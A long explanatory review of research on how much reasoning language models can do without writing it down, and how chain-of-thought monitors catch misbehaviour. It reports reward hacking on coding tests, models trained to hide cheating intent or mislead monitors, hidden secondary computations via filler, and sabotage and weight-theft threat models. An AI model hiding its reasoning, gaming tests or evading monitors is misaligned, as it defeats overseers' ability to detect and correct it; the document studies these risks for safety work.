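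However, models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a very simple test of this kind on newly trained models, which had to follow one link in the prompt and then read off a person's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Every other configuration stayed within five percentage points of guessing.

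### Why the second hop fails

One explanation is that information flows only one way through the layers, from low to high. If a model stores the fact about Russ's marriage in a higher layer than the fact about Hay's birthplace, it identifies Hay too late to look up the city. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this depth-local storage.

The order in which the layers store facts can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the layers above, but the model still performed close to chance on the combined questions.

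They suspect a mismatch of formats. Learning who Russ married teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal pattern that makes the model write a name may not let it retrieve facts about that person. Fu and colleagues found something similar in looped transformers, which have recurrent depth and so can use the same stored facts again on a second pass. After the first pass, the middle name could be read almost perfectly from the activations, yet the activations didn't resemble the pattern that the name produces when it enters as a token. Their design feeds back both kinds of signal, and it learned to combine facts almost perfectly on artificial tasks.

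Writing the middle name down solves both problems, because the model processes the written token from the lowest layer again and receives it in the format it expects. Recurrent depth, which runs the same layers repeatedly, solves at least the first problem without producing any text. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the best looped models solved chains of up to 25 hops, the longest tested, with ten passes through their layers. Models trained with a fixed number of passes levelled off at about 15 hops.

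The mixed results for invented facts may also depend on how a model has used the second fact before. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine facts reliably when the second hop resembles combinations from their training, and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. Ordinary text may well connect Scala's creator with other facts, but nothing in Llama's original training could have connected Hay's birthplace with other facts.

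### Natural facts and newer models

Tests on real facts are closer to what models do in use, but they bring back the risk that models have memorised the answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Sohee Yang and colleagues, addresses this by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The models it tested are now old, but its results show how much performance can depend on the type of fact. The best model scored 80 percent when the middle fact was a country and 5 percent when it was a year, a difference that an average would hide.

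Larger models may be getting better at such questions. When Balesni and colleagues tested frontier models on two-hop questions about real facts, the models still did better if they could write out their reasoning, but the gap seemed to narrow in larger models. The researchers warn that the models could have memorised some of the answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, many newer models did arithmetic more accurately when they were given the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler tokens, so tests with a plain prompt can underestimate what a model can do silently.

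Memorisation is less likely to explain correct answers on longer chains, because there are far more possible combinations than anyone has written about. But a model can still memorise part of a chain. The question "Where was the spouse of the performer of Imagine born?" has three hops, but a model that has learned to link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono needs only two. So a correct answer to a three-hop question doesn't show that the model made three separate look-ups.

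Fact-chaining scores are also hard to compare with GPT-5.4's depth of seven. Each step on a star graph is the same look-up in a short list that the prompt gives in full, while each hop between facts may require a different kind of knowledge from a different part of the network. A model can therefore have a much lower value of c for connecting facts it knows than for searching a list.

### What is left of the ceiling

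*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that trained models can chain at least five times as many hidden steps as earlier work had measured. According to the paper, this is enough to determine an output without leaving a trace in the written reasoning.

Given this, the ceiling in *The Depth Ceiling* is not a limit on what transformers can do silently. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis wrote in their main text that their results didn't rule out deeper latent planning, but in an appendix they called written reasoning "a fundamental necessity" for complex planning. That stronger claim no longer holds at the depths they tested. A fixed number of layers still limits how many steps a transformer can reason through silently, but that limit is well above seven or eight.

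The finding about discovery still holds: models that got feedback only on their final answers, at one depth, didn't find deep strategies by themselves. This offers some reassurance about a model that nobody has tried to make secretive, because it would have to find a long hidden computation by chance before training could reward it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that someone has trained to reason silently, whether to save tokens or to plant a hidden aim. A developer who wants to rely on the ceiling therefore has to know how the model was trained, which an outside evaluator usually can't check.

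The value of c in a safety case changes too. In the earlier invented example, planting a flaw in a login system took ten dependent steps. If star-graph steps were equivalent to planning steps, GPT-5.4's depth of seven would suggest that it had to write down part of that plan. Further training could remove that need without changing the architecture, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement after every round.

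A star-graph score could be either too high or too low as an estimate of how much of a harmful plan a model could form without writing it down. Steps in a real plan differ from one another and involve choices, which should make them harder to chain than identical look-ups. But real tasks also contain familiar patterns and partial clues that a model can use to skip steps, and star graphs exclude these by design. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis accept that such clues might help a model partly overcome the difficulty of discovery.

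## Capability tests: what models solve with no written reasoning

Tests with star graphs and chained facts count hidden steps, but nobody knows how many such steps a real task contains. Capability tests instead measure by how long a person would need to solve the same problem.

In a no-CoT test, the model has to answer without writing any reasoning first. The tester turns off the model's reasoning mode, tells it to reply with only the answer, and shows it solved examples in that format, often ten. If the developer's interface allows it, the tester also starts the reply with "Answer:", which leaves little room for other text before the answer.

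To turn the results into a time horizon, researchers estimate how long each problem would take a person and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The usual method comes from METR, and the curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, P(t) is the chance that the model succeeds, and k sets how fast success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the horizon. A model that solves 80 percent of one-minute problems, half of four-minute problems and 20 percent of sixteen-minute problems has a horizon of four minutes (with k = 1).

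### Mathematics problems a few minutes long

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied this method to competition mathematics. He first had to find problems that models hadn't memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 percent of problems correctly without written reasoning on well-known sets, including past papers of the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. It did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that it was remembering answers. Anthropic likewise attributes Opus 4.6's high score without written reasoning on the 2025 AIME to leaked problems.

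Greenblatt therefore collected 907 easier problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from obscure Hungarian competitions. The success rate fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of the problems when the prompt contained one copy of each and 51 percent when it contained five. With five copies, it solved about half the problems that would take a person three to four minutes, so its horizon was around three and a half minutes. Anthropic repeated the measurement and got about 3.3 minutes with five copies and 2.4 with one.

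One problem in that range is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right but got another problem wrong, which was to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight). The octopus problem has a standard formula that a model could know, while the palindrome problem requires checking some cases.

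The human times are the weak point because they are estimates, not measurements. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. If its estimates are all double the correct times, the true horizon is half the reported one. That error would cancel out in comparisons between models, but an error that varies with difficulty would not. Opus 4.5 also took the test itself, and it may have judged familiar problems to be quick. Greenblatt considers its estimates probably not very meaningful below half a minute, and he left the weakest models out of his horizon results.

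Accuracy doesn't depend on those estimates. The table shows it for some of the models he tested.

| Model | Problem shown once | Five copies | Once, then counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
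| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

Models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning has clearly grown, though part of the spread in results comes from comparing small models with large ones. Opus 4.5 beat its predecessor from about six months earlier by eight percentage points, but Anthropic measured the same horizon for Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4.5.

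### Three minutes and five hours

In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on software tasks where the model could reason in writing, almost a hundred times as long as 3.3 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that most other reasonable ways of modelling the results would lower the horizons of recent models, though generally within its very wide margins of error, so the ratio could be somewhat smaller.

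The ratio only roughly indicates how much written reasoning helps. Competition mathematics and software engineering are different kinds of work, and METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty even within its own results. The two scales also use different people, able teenagers for one and skilled professionals for the other. METR's agents could also run code, read the errors and try again, so part of their advantage came from tools and saved files rather than from the chain of thought.

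A cleaner comparison uses the same problems with and without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of Greenblatt's set when given up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, twice its score without any. The higher score is too close to the maximum to estimate a time horizon, particularly as Greenblatt suspects that around 2 percent or more of his answer key is wrong.

### Why extra text helps when it contains no working

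Giving a model five copies of a problem can help even though the extra copies contain nothing new. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) point out in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that attention reaches only earlier text. If a prompt lists fifty names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes every name before it has seen the question. In a second copy, each name comes after the question. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on such lists from 21 to 97 percent.

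Across seven models and a range of benchmarks, repeating the question significantly improved 47 of 70 results and worsened none. It made little difference when the models reasoned in writing, perhaps because they often begin by restating the question. *PARTREP* (2026) found that repeating only the tokens that were hardest to predict kept most of the benefit, which offers some support for this explanation.

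Filler, such as a row of dots, doesn't give the model a second look at the problem, so any benefit from it needs another explanation. According to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, early results were discouraging. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with full stops and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with specialized training and on tasks that split into parallel parts. Greenblatt then found that many recent models benefit from filler without special training. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to gain measurably from filler or repeats of the problem, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it.

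Brauer and colleagues examined the activations of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). In DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared in the activations at the first few filler dots, the second at later dots, and their sum in the highest layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. So the filler let the model look up the two numbers at separate positions, but it still needed both before it could add them. On small systems of equations, 25 dots spread the intermediate values over more positions, but the values formed in the same order through the layers as without filler.

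This fits the limit that depth imposes. Filler adds width, which helps little when each step of a calculation depends on the one before. Anthropic argues on these grounds that any reasoning Mythos Preview does over filler must be almost strictly parallel, and so poses much less risk than ordinary written reasoning would if it were hidden. But Brauer and colleagues report that in Greenblatt's tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent, which fits less easily because each hop depends on the one before. Perhaps the model recalls each fact more reliably or makes several attempts at the chain in parallel, but nobody has shown which.

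Repeating the problem or adding filler gives a modest benefit. Greenblatt estimates that once a model can use repeats well, they lengthen its horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and that filler levels off at the same gain. The effect also depends on the prompt. On generated arithmetic, ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 68 percent, but counting to 100 instead lowered it to 32 percent. Leviathan and colleagues found no benefit from padding prompts with full stops, even for DeepSeek V3, though Brauer and colleagues later found that this model does benefit on other tasks. So if one kind of filler doesn't help a model, that is only weak evidence that it can't use any.

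### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, from July 2026, is the broadest study of filler so far. The researchers tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, using 1,000 problems of each kind. A third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, was too easy for nearly every model, so they left it out of most of the comparison. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of pi and the word "pause" repeated, and used the numbers from 1 to 100 to compare models. Every question got the same filler, so it couldn't carry information about any particular answer.

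| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (less controlled) | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
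| Claude Opus 4.6 (less controlled) | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (less controlled) | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

Some or all of the 30-point jump for Opus 4.6 is probably not real. Some models write out their working despite the instruction not to. The researchers discarded those answers, but models do this more often on hard problems, so the remaining answers tend to come from easier ones. When Opus 4.5 wrote its own counting filler, it reasoned explicitly about 61 percent of the time, and 67 percent of the remaining answers were correct. When the researchers wrote "Answer:" for the model, the explicit reasoning almost stopped and accuracy was 57 to 58 percent. The interfaces for Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models don't permit this. Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about 90 percent of the time when asked to produce the filler, so its score may come from a small set of easier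 problems.

Filler can also change a score without helping the model reason. When the filler was animal names, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication fell from 91 percent to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the filler from drawing on any of the text before it, including the question. Qwen3-235B still gained about three points on multiplication, as it had without the block, so it can't have been using the filler to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues have stronger evidence that models use filler to work on a problem. When they moved the activations at the filler positions from one problem to another, the answers shifted towards those of the first problem.

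The July researchers also tested whether filler could help a model pursue a second objective. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5 to 44.5 percent without reducing its accuracy on the other multiplications. With a harder rule about the remainder after division by 3, the change was not significant. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model could have applied the easier rule by checking only the last digit of each. The prompt stated the rule and "N/A" appeared in the output, and the researchers don't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case, but the test does show a model doing an extra computation that no written step reveals.

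Training models to use filler helped surprisingly little. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and let it choose its own filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was right was only about one percentage point higher than after training without filler, and no advantage from filler lasted at test time. Training on examples didn't produce an advantage either. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports success with a different method, which trains the model to use filler inside fixed blocks as a workspace, so the negative result may apply only to the training methods the researchers tried and not to filler in general.

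The same researchers tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide work on one question inside its written reasoning about another. It never learned to, and found ways to get the reward without hiding anything. Rewarding the model for answering correctly while its reasoning misled an untrained copy of itself had more effect. The model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue for a wrong conclusion, and then give its first answer. A monitor that relied on the final lines of that reasoning would be wrong, although the right answer was still in the text.

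### From quick answers to silent plans

In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic cited the mathematics results as part of its evidence that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't repeatedly work out a complex sabotage plan from scratch without being easily detected. It also cited sabotage tests in which the model did poorly when its extended thinking was monitored or switched off. The sabotage tests are more direct evidence of the danger. Mathematics is very different work from sabotage, so a mathematics score could overstate or understate the model's ability to plan sabotage.

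Developers train models heavily on mathematics. Anthropic takes this as a reason to think Opus 4.6 was not underperforming on purpose, but it also means the scores may overstate what the model can do without written reasoning in an unfamiliar setting, such as a company's security system. But Greenblatt thinks mathematics is unusually serial. If so, a model might handle work that splits into parallel parts better than its horizon suggests.

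An agent's context also contains more unrelated text than a test question does. Greenblatt found that 300 words of meaningless Latin helped Opus 4.5 as much as counting did. Pages of honest reasoning about an innocent task might similarly help a model with a second, hidden task, though the July study didn't test ordinary reasoning as filler. If the gain stayed near 1.3 times, it wouldn't change the conclusions much.

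The larger difficulty is that the horizon describes one answer, while an agent makes hundreds of decisions. A programmer could think of storing the result for a benchmark's only file in a minute or so, so that cheat is probably within reach of a model with a three-minute horizon. Planning the whole theft of a company's weights in one answer is far beyond it. An agent could split the theft into short decisions, but a 50 percent chance of success on each is too low if it must not slip. On the curve given earlier, with h = 3.3 minutes and k = 1, a 95 percent chance of success requires t to be a nineteenth of h, or about ten seconds of human thought. Real values of k may differ, but a model that needs such reliability can silently handle only problems much shorter than its horizon.

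How long this protection lasts depends on how fast the silent horizon grows, because models need written reasoning for fewer tasks as their silent ability rises. Going from 3.3 minutes to an hour takes just over four doublings, and going to an eight-hour day takes just over seven. METR's horizons for work with written reasoning have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, silent reasoning would reach an hour in about a year and a half and a working day in a little over two and a half years. At one doubling every nine months, it would reach an hour in about three years and a working day in about five and a half. In the slower case, the gap between silent and written reasoning could keep widening, but models would still be able to do more and more tasks of a given length without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

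A doubling every 131 days is a sevenfold rise each year, while the depth of open models grows by an estimated 22 percent a year. Silent horizons could keep that pace only if training made much better use of existing layers or developers changed the design. Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, which is mildly reassuring, though it covers a single release. The GPT results are more worrying, since GPT-5.2 scored 23 percent on the July arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 scored almost 100. The researchers could not fully control either test, and arithmetic is a narrow skill that a developer could have trained directly. Finding out whether silent reasoning improved as sharply on other tasks would require running GPT-5.5 on new word problems and timing people on the same problems.

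## Monitoring experiments: reading the reasoning against reading only outputs

Models often write out plans to cheat that they could probably have made silently. Monitoring experiments measure how much this helps by comparing what a monitor catches when it reads the reasoning with what it catches from outputs alone.

### Cheating on coding tests

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the best-known comparison, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model, roughly of the o3-mini generation, to write code that passes a set of tests. The model found two general ways to pass without solving the problem: ending the program before all the tests had run, or making the testing software skip tests. Researchers call such tricks reward hacks because they earn the training reward without doing the work developers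 intended.

The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored. It caught 95 percent of these hacks when it read the chain of thought along with the actions, and 60 percent when it read only the actions. The 60 percent seems rather low, since both hacks leave visible traces in the code. But a weak monitor can fail to recognize why a line of code matters, and the chain of thought often explains it.

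The comparison covers only hacks the researchers knew about. If a model cheated in a way that neither its reasoning nor its code revealed, the cheat would be missing from both percentages.

Baker and colleagues then tried penalising the model during training whenever the CoT monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training made the model cheat less. With more, it still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention, so the monitor could no longer rely on the text. Evidently, the model could cheat without writing out its intention.

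### Three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, followed this with a much broader set of evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They sorted their tests into three kinds, and Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, give examples of each:

- Intervention tests: researchers run the same question with and without something that might sway the model, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether it did. They might add a hint about the answer to a hard science question, or give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.
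- Process tests: the monitor has to find the steps that lead to the solution. For a set of physics questions with known solution paths, it lists the theorems the model used. Researchers then count the correct answers for which it found at least one complete path.
- Outcome-property tests: the monitor has to predict something about the final response. In one test, the model gets a question about a chart, but the image is missing. The monitor predicts whether the model will admit this or answer as if it had seen the chart.

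Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that most frontier models of late 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then had not materially reduced monitorability. Newer models may differ. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

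Weak monitors also improved when they could reason for longer, and the extra time helped more when they could read the model's chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them, improved results further.

Some of the tests do not distinguish well between models. When Van Deventer and colleagues ran six of them on 12 models, scores bunched near the maximum on the physics questions and near the minimum on a test of whether a suggestion had swayed the model's moral judgement. Developers have still started using the public versions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the process and intervention tests on Beam, an open-weight model. The company rates Beam's loss-of-control risk as limited, partly because it found no material erosion of monitorability.

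### How the score works

A monitor that flags every transcript will catch every cheat, so the share of cheats caught is not enough to judge it by. Guan and colleagues use a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour, and specificity is how often it lets through cases that don't.

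Suppose the coding agent described earlier attempts its task 200 times. In 80 attempts it cheats by storing the result for the benchmark's only file, and in the other 120 it writes honest code. A CoT monitor flags 68 of the 80 cheats and 12 of the 120 honest attempts. Its sensitivity is 68/80 = 0.85 and its specificity is 108/120 = 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.765. An output-only monitor also raises 12 false alarms but flags only 40 of the cheats, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average, when it flags half of all cases.

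This score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it is good for comparing models but a poor guide to how well a monitor would work in daily use. If only 10 attempts in 10,000 are cheats, the same CoT monitor will flag eight or nine of them, along with about 1,000 honest attempts.

Intervention tests must also account for the possibility that a model given a hint reaches the hinted answer independently. Suppose a model gives that answer in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 80 percent with it. By the calculation Bürger and colleagues used for the thyroid records, the hint accounts for at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 75 percent of the matching answers in the hinted runs. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60 percent of these matching answers, Wang and colleagues divide 0.6 by 0.75 to get a score of 0.8, with scores capped at 1.

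Their score does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that always blamed the hint would get the maximum score of 1. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the version from Guan and colleagues multiplies this sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificity terms. If the sensitivity were 0.8 and the specificity terms were 0.81 and 1, the geometric mean would be 0.9 and the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

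Even then, the calculation shows how many answers the hint changed, but not which ones. A monitor could flag the right number of answers and still include some that the model would have given without the hint. The score also leaves out any influence on the reasoning that didn't change the answer, which a developer might also want to know about.

### A small model that writes more

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Developers can often choose between a small model that reasons at length and an equally capable large model that reasons briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computation in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a monitorability tax.

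Some invented figures show how large the tax might be. The computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens uses about 100 units. A model with 20 billion parameters that needs 8,000 tokens for the same result uses about 160. The developer needs 60 percent more computation, and the monitor gets eight times as much text.

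The smaller model would probably also have fewer layers. If depth grows with the fourth root of size, as Sheffield and colleagues found, a model a fifth of the size has about a third less depth, so it should have to write more often during a long task. The comparison by Guan and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of length. Which one helps matters little to the developer, but the large model will often answer faster, which customers may prefer.

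Longer reasoning isn't necessarily easier to monitor. Wang and colleagues compared changes in reasoning length with changes in monitorability across 32 combinations of model, task and instruction, and found a weak correlation of 0.25 that was not statistically significant. More text helps only if some of it concerns what the monitor is meant to detect.

### When the answer gives nothing away

The most detailed comparison of what monitors gain from reading the reasoning and from reading only outputs comes from the same experiments by Wang and colleagues. They used two small Ouro models with recurrent depth, which normally loop through their layers four times. The researchers also tried six and eight loops, which increased the hidden computation without changing the models' weights.

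The models worked on eight tasks in which something in the prompt could determine the answer. In five tasks, this was a correct guess from the user. In the other three, it was an extra condition, such as a preference, that the model was supposed to take into account. A separate model read the answer, the reasoning or both, and judged whether the text attributed the answer to the guess or condition. The table gives average scores, without the penalty for false alarms.

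| Model | Answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, four loops | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B, eight loops | 37.3% | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B, four loops | 33.0% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B, eight loops | 16.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% |

The averages combine very different results for the two types of task. With the 2.6-billion-parameter model at four loops, a monitor reading only the answers scored between 80 and 96 percent on the three tasks with a condition. Those answers often mentioned the condition, so reading the reasoning added fairly little. On four of the five tasks with a guess, the same monitor scored about 5 percent or less. A correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from the user, so a monitor needs the reasoning to distinguish the two.

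With more loops, the smaller model's answers revealed much less. On the task about preferences, the answer-only score fell from 46 percent at four loops to 3 percent at eight, while the reasoning-only score stayed at 100 percent. The larger model showed no such fall. So changing a model can also make its outputs less informative.

In ordinary use, doubling the number of loops hardly affected what a monitor could learn from the reasoning. Doubling made more difference when the researchers told the models to conceal the guess. The smaller model's reasoning-only score fell from 78 to 42 percent on logic problems, from 41 to 24 on science and from 54 to 44 on engineering, but it didn't decline consistently on the other five tasks. In some of the examples from deeper settings, the model treated the guess as a check on its own work or didn't mention it at all.

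It is unclear how far these results apply to models that are good at latent reasoning. Accuracy rose only slightly when the Ouro models ran for twice as many loops as normal, so they may not have made much use of the extra depth. Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Its average reasoning-only score was 81 percent, against 66 to 77 percent for the others. Looping doesn't automatically make a model harder to monitor, but the models also differed in their training, which could easily matter more than looping.

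### Can models control what they write?

Stress tests in 2025 found that models mostly fail to hide reasoning they need for a task, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes. A model might still be able to control reasoning it doesn't need. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a study by OpenAI and several universities. Their evaluation, CoT-Control, measures CoT controllability, which is how often a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to.

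Each of the more than 13,000 tasks in CoT-Control combines a question from an existing science, general knowledge or programming benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. In other tasks, it has to reason in capital letters or include a given sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. The researchers also gave models similar instructions for the final output, to check that the models could follow them at all.

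Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists the 13 models in the study:

- OpenAI: o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters
- Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5
- Others: Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1

The models were much better at controlling their outputs than their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 61.9 percent of the instructions in its output and only 2.7 percent in its reasoning, according to figures abhayesian quotes on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports scores of 37.8 to 69.3 percent for outputs. Most models scored below 10 percent for reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 scored lowest at 0.1 percent.

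Published accounts disagree about the highest score for reasoning. The Decoder gives 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam gives about 15.4 percent, the figure that Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), writing for METR, reports for GPT-5.2. Either way, the highest score for reasoning is below the lowest score for outputs.

Models often failed even when their reasoning showed what they were supposed to do. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote in its reasoning that it had already broken the instruction, and then used the word four more times. Stronger models were more likely to discuss the instruction in their chain of thought even when the instruction prohibited this, which a monitor could easily detect.

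Controllability fell as the reasoning got longer and the problems got harder. The Decoder reports that when the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, GPT-5.2 Thinking controlled it 0.2 percent of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3 percent. This may be partly because a single slip is enough to break many of these instructions. A model that slips in one sentence out of a hundred would get through 20 sentences without a slip about 82 percent of the time, but through 200 only about 13 percent of the time. A model trying to keep a plan out of a long chain of thought would face the same problem, since one revealing sentence could be enough to expose the plan.

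Among open-weight models, larger ones had more control. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced control more than tenfold, though some of that reduction could come from the longer reasoning that such training tends to produce. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points, a sizeable change given that most scores were below 10 percent. When the researchers optimised prompts to increase control, the gains barely carried over to new kinds of instruction.

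OpenAI's models don't follow the reassuring trend from reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that their scores rose from 2.6 percent for GPT-5 to 6.0 percent for GPT-5.1 and 15.4 percent for GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI apparently isn't certain why. He also fine-tuned four open-weight models on 240 examples of following instructions in the chain of thought, which raised their average CoT-Control score from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. Few developers would train for this on purpose, but the result suggests that a little accidental training pressure may be enough to raise low scores. He has not shown that the fine-tuning made the models harder to monitor.

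### What a low score means

Low controllability may not mean that a model can't mislead a monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues studied eight kinds of instruction and found that most failures happened at the very first token. Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with "Okay" almost every time, and that alone breaks an instruction to write in capitals. But a model could begin with "Okay" and still leave out a motive. The tests therefore partly measure a fixed habit at the start of the text, which could make models look less able to control the rest than they are.

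They also compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models. On the physics process test, models that were better at leaving out words or avoiding the first person tended to be less monitorable, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37. Models that were better at adding material or changing the style tended to be more monitorable, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. These figures are tentative because there were few models and scores on that test were close to the maximum, but they suggest that averaging over all instructions combines abilities that relate differently to monitorability. The ability to leave information out seems the most worrying for monitoring.

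Following an instruction also differs from pursuing one's own goal. A model that fails to reason in capitals when a user asks could still have learned in training not to mention a certain kind of cheat. Baker and colleagues produced something like this with their penalty, though no one told the model to hide anything.

### Needed reasoning and habitual reasoning

To test necessity, an experiment has to show that a model fails when it can't write the reasoning in question. The 95 percent figure from Baker and colleagues reflects propensity instead, since the model later cheated without declaring its intention. Most intervention and outcome-property tests also measure propensity, because copying a user's guess or pretending to have seen a chart takes so little thought that a model could do either without writing out its reasoning.

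The process tests come closer to testing whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, because some physics questions may be too hard to solve without writing. Researchers could check by giving the model the same questions without chain of thought. If it solved half of them, the theorems it had written for that half would be evidence only that it habitually writes them down. The other half would be more informative about whether it needs to.

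*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses hard benchmarks and grades reasoning only when the answer is correct, to focus on reasoning the model needed. A grader model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). Converted to percentages, the average scores for five reasoning models were between 97 and 100 for legibility and between 95 and 99 for coverage.

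Those scores are high, but models don't always need written reasoning to answer questions that people find hard. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably memorized many past answers to the AIME, one of the benchmarks. A full score for coverage also doesn't rule out a hidden purpose, since the steps can be complete without mentioning it.

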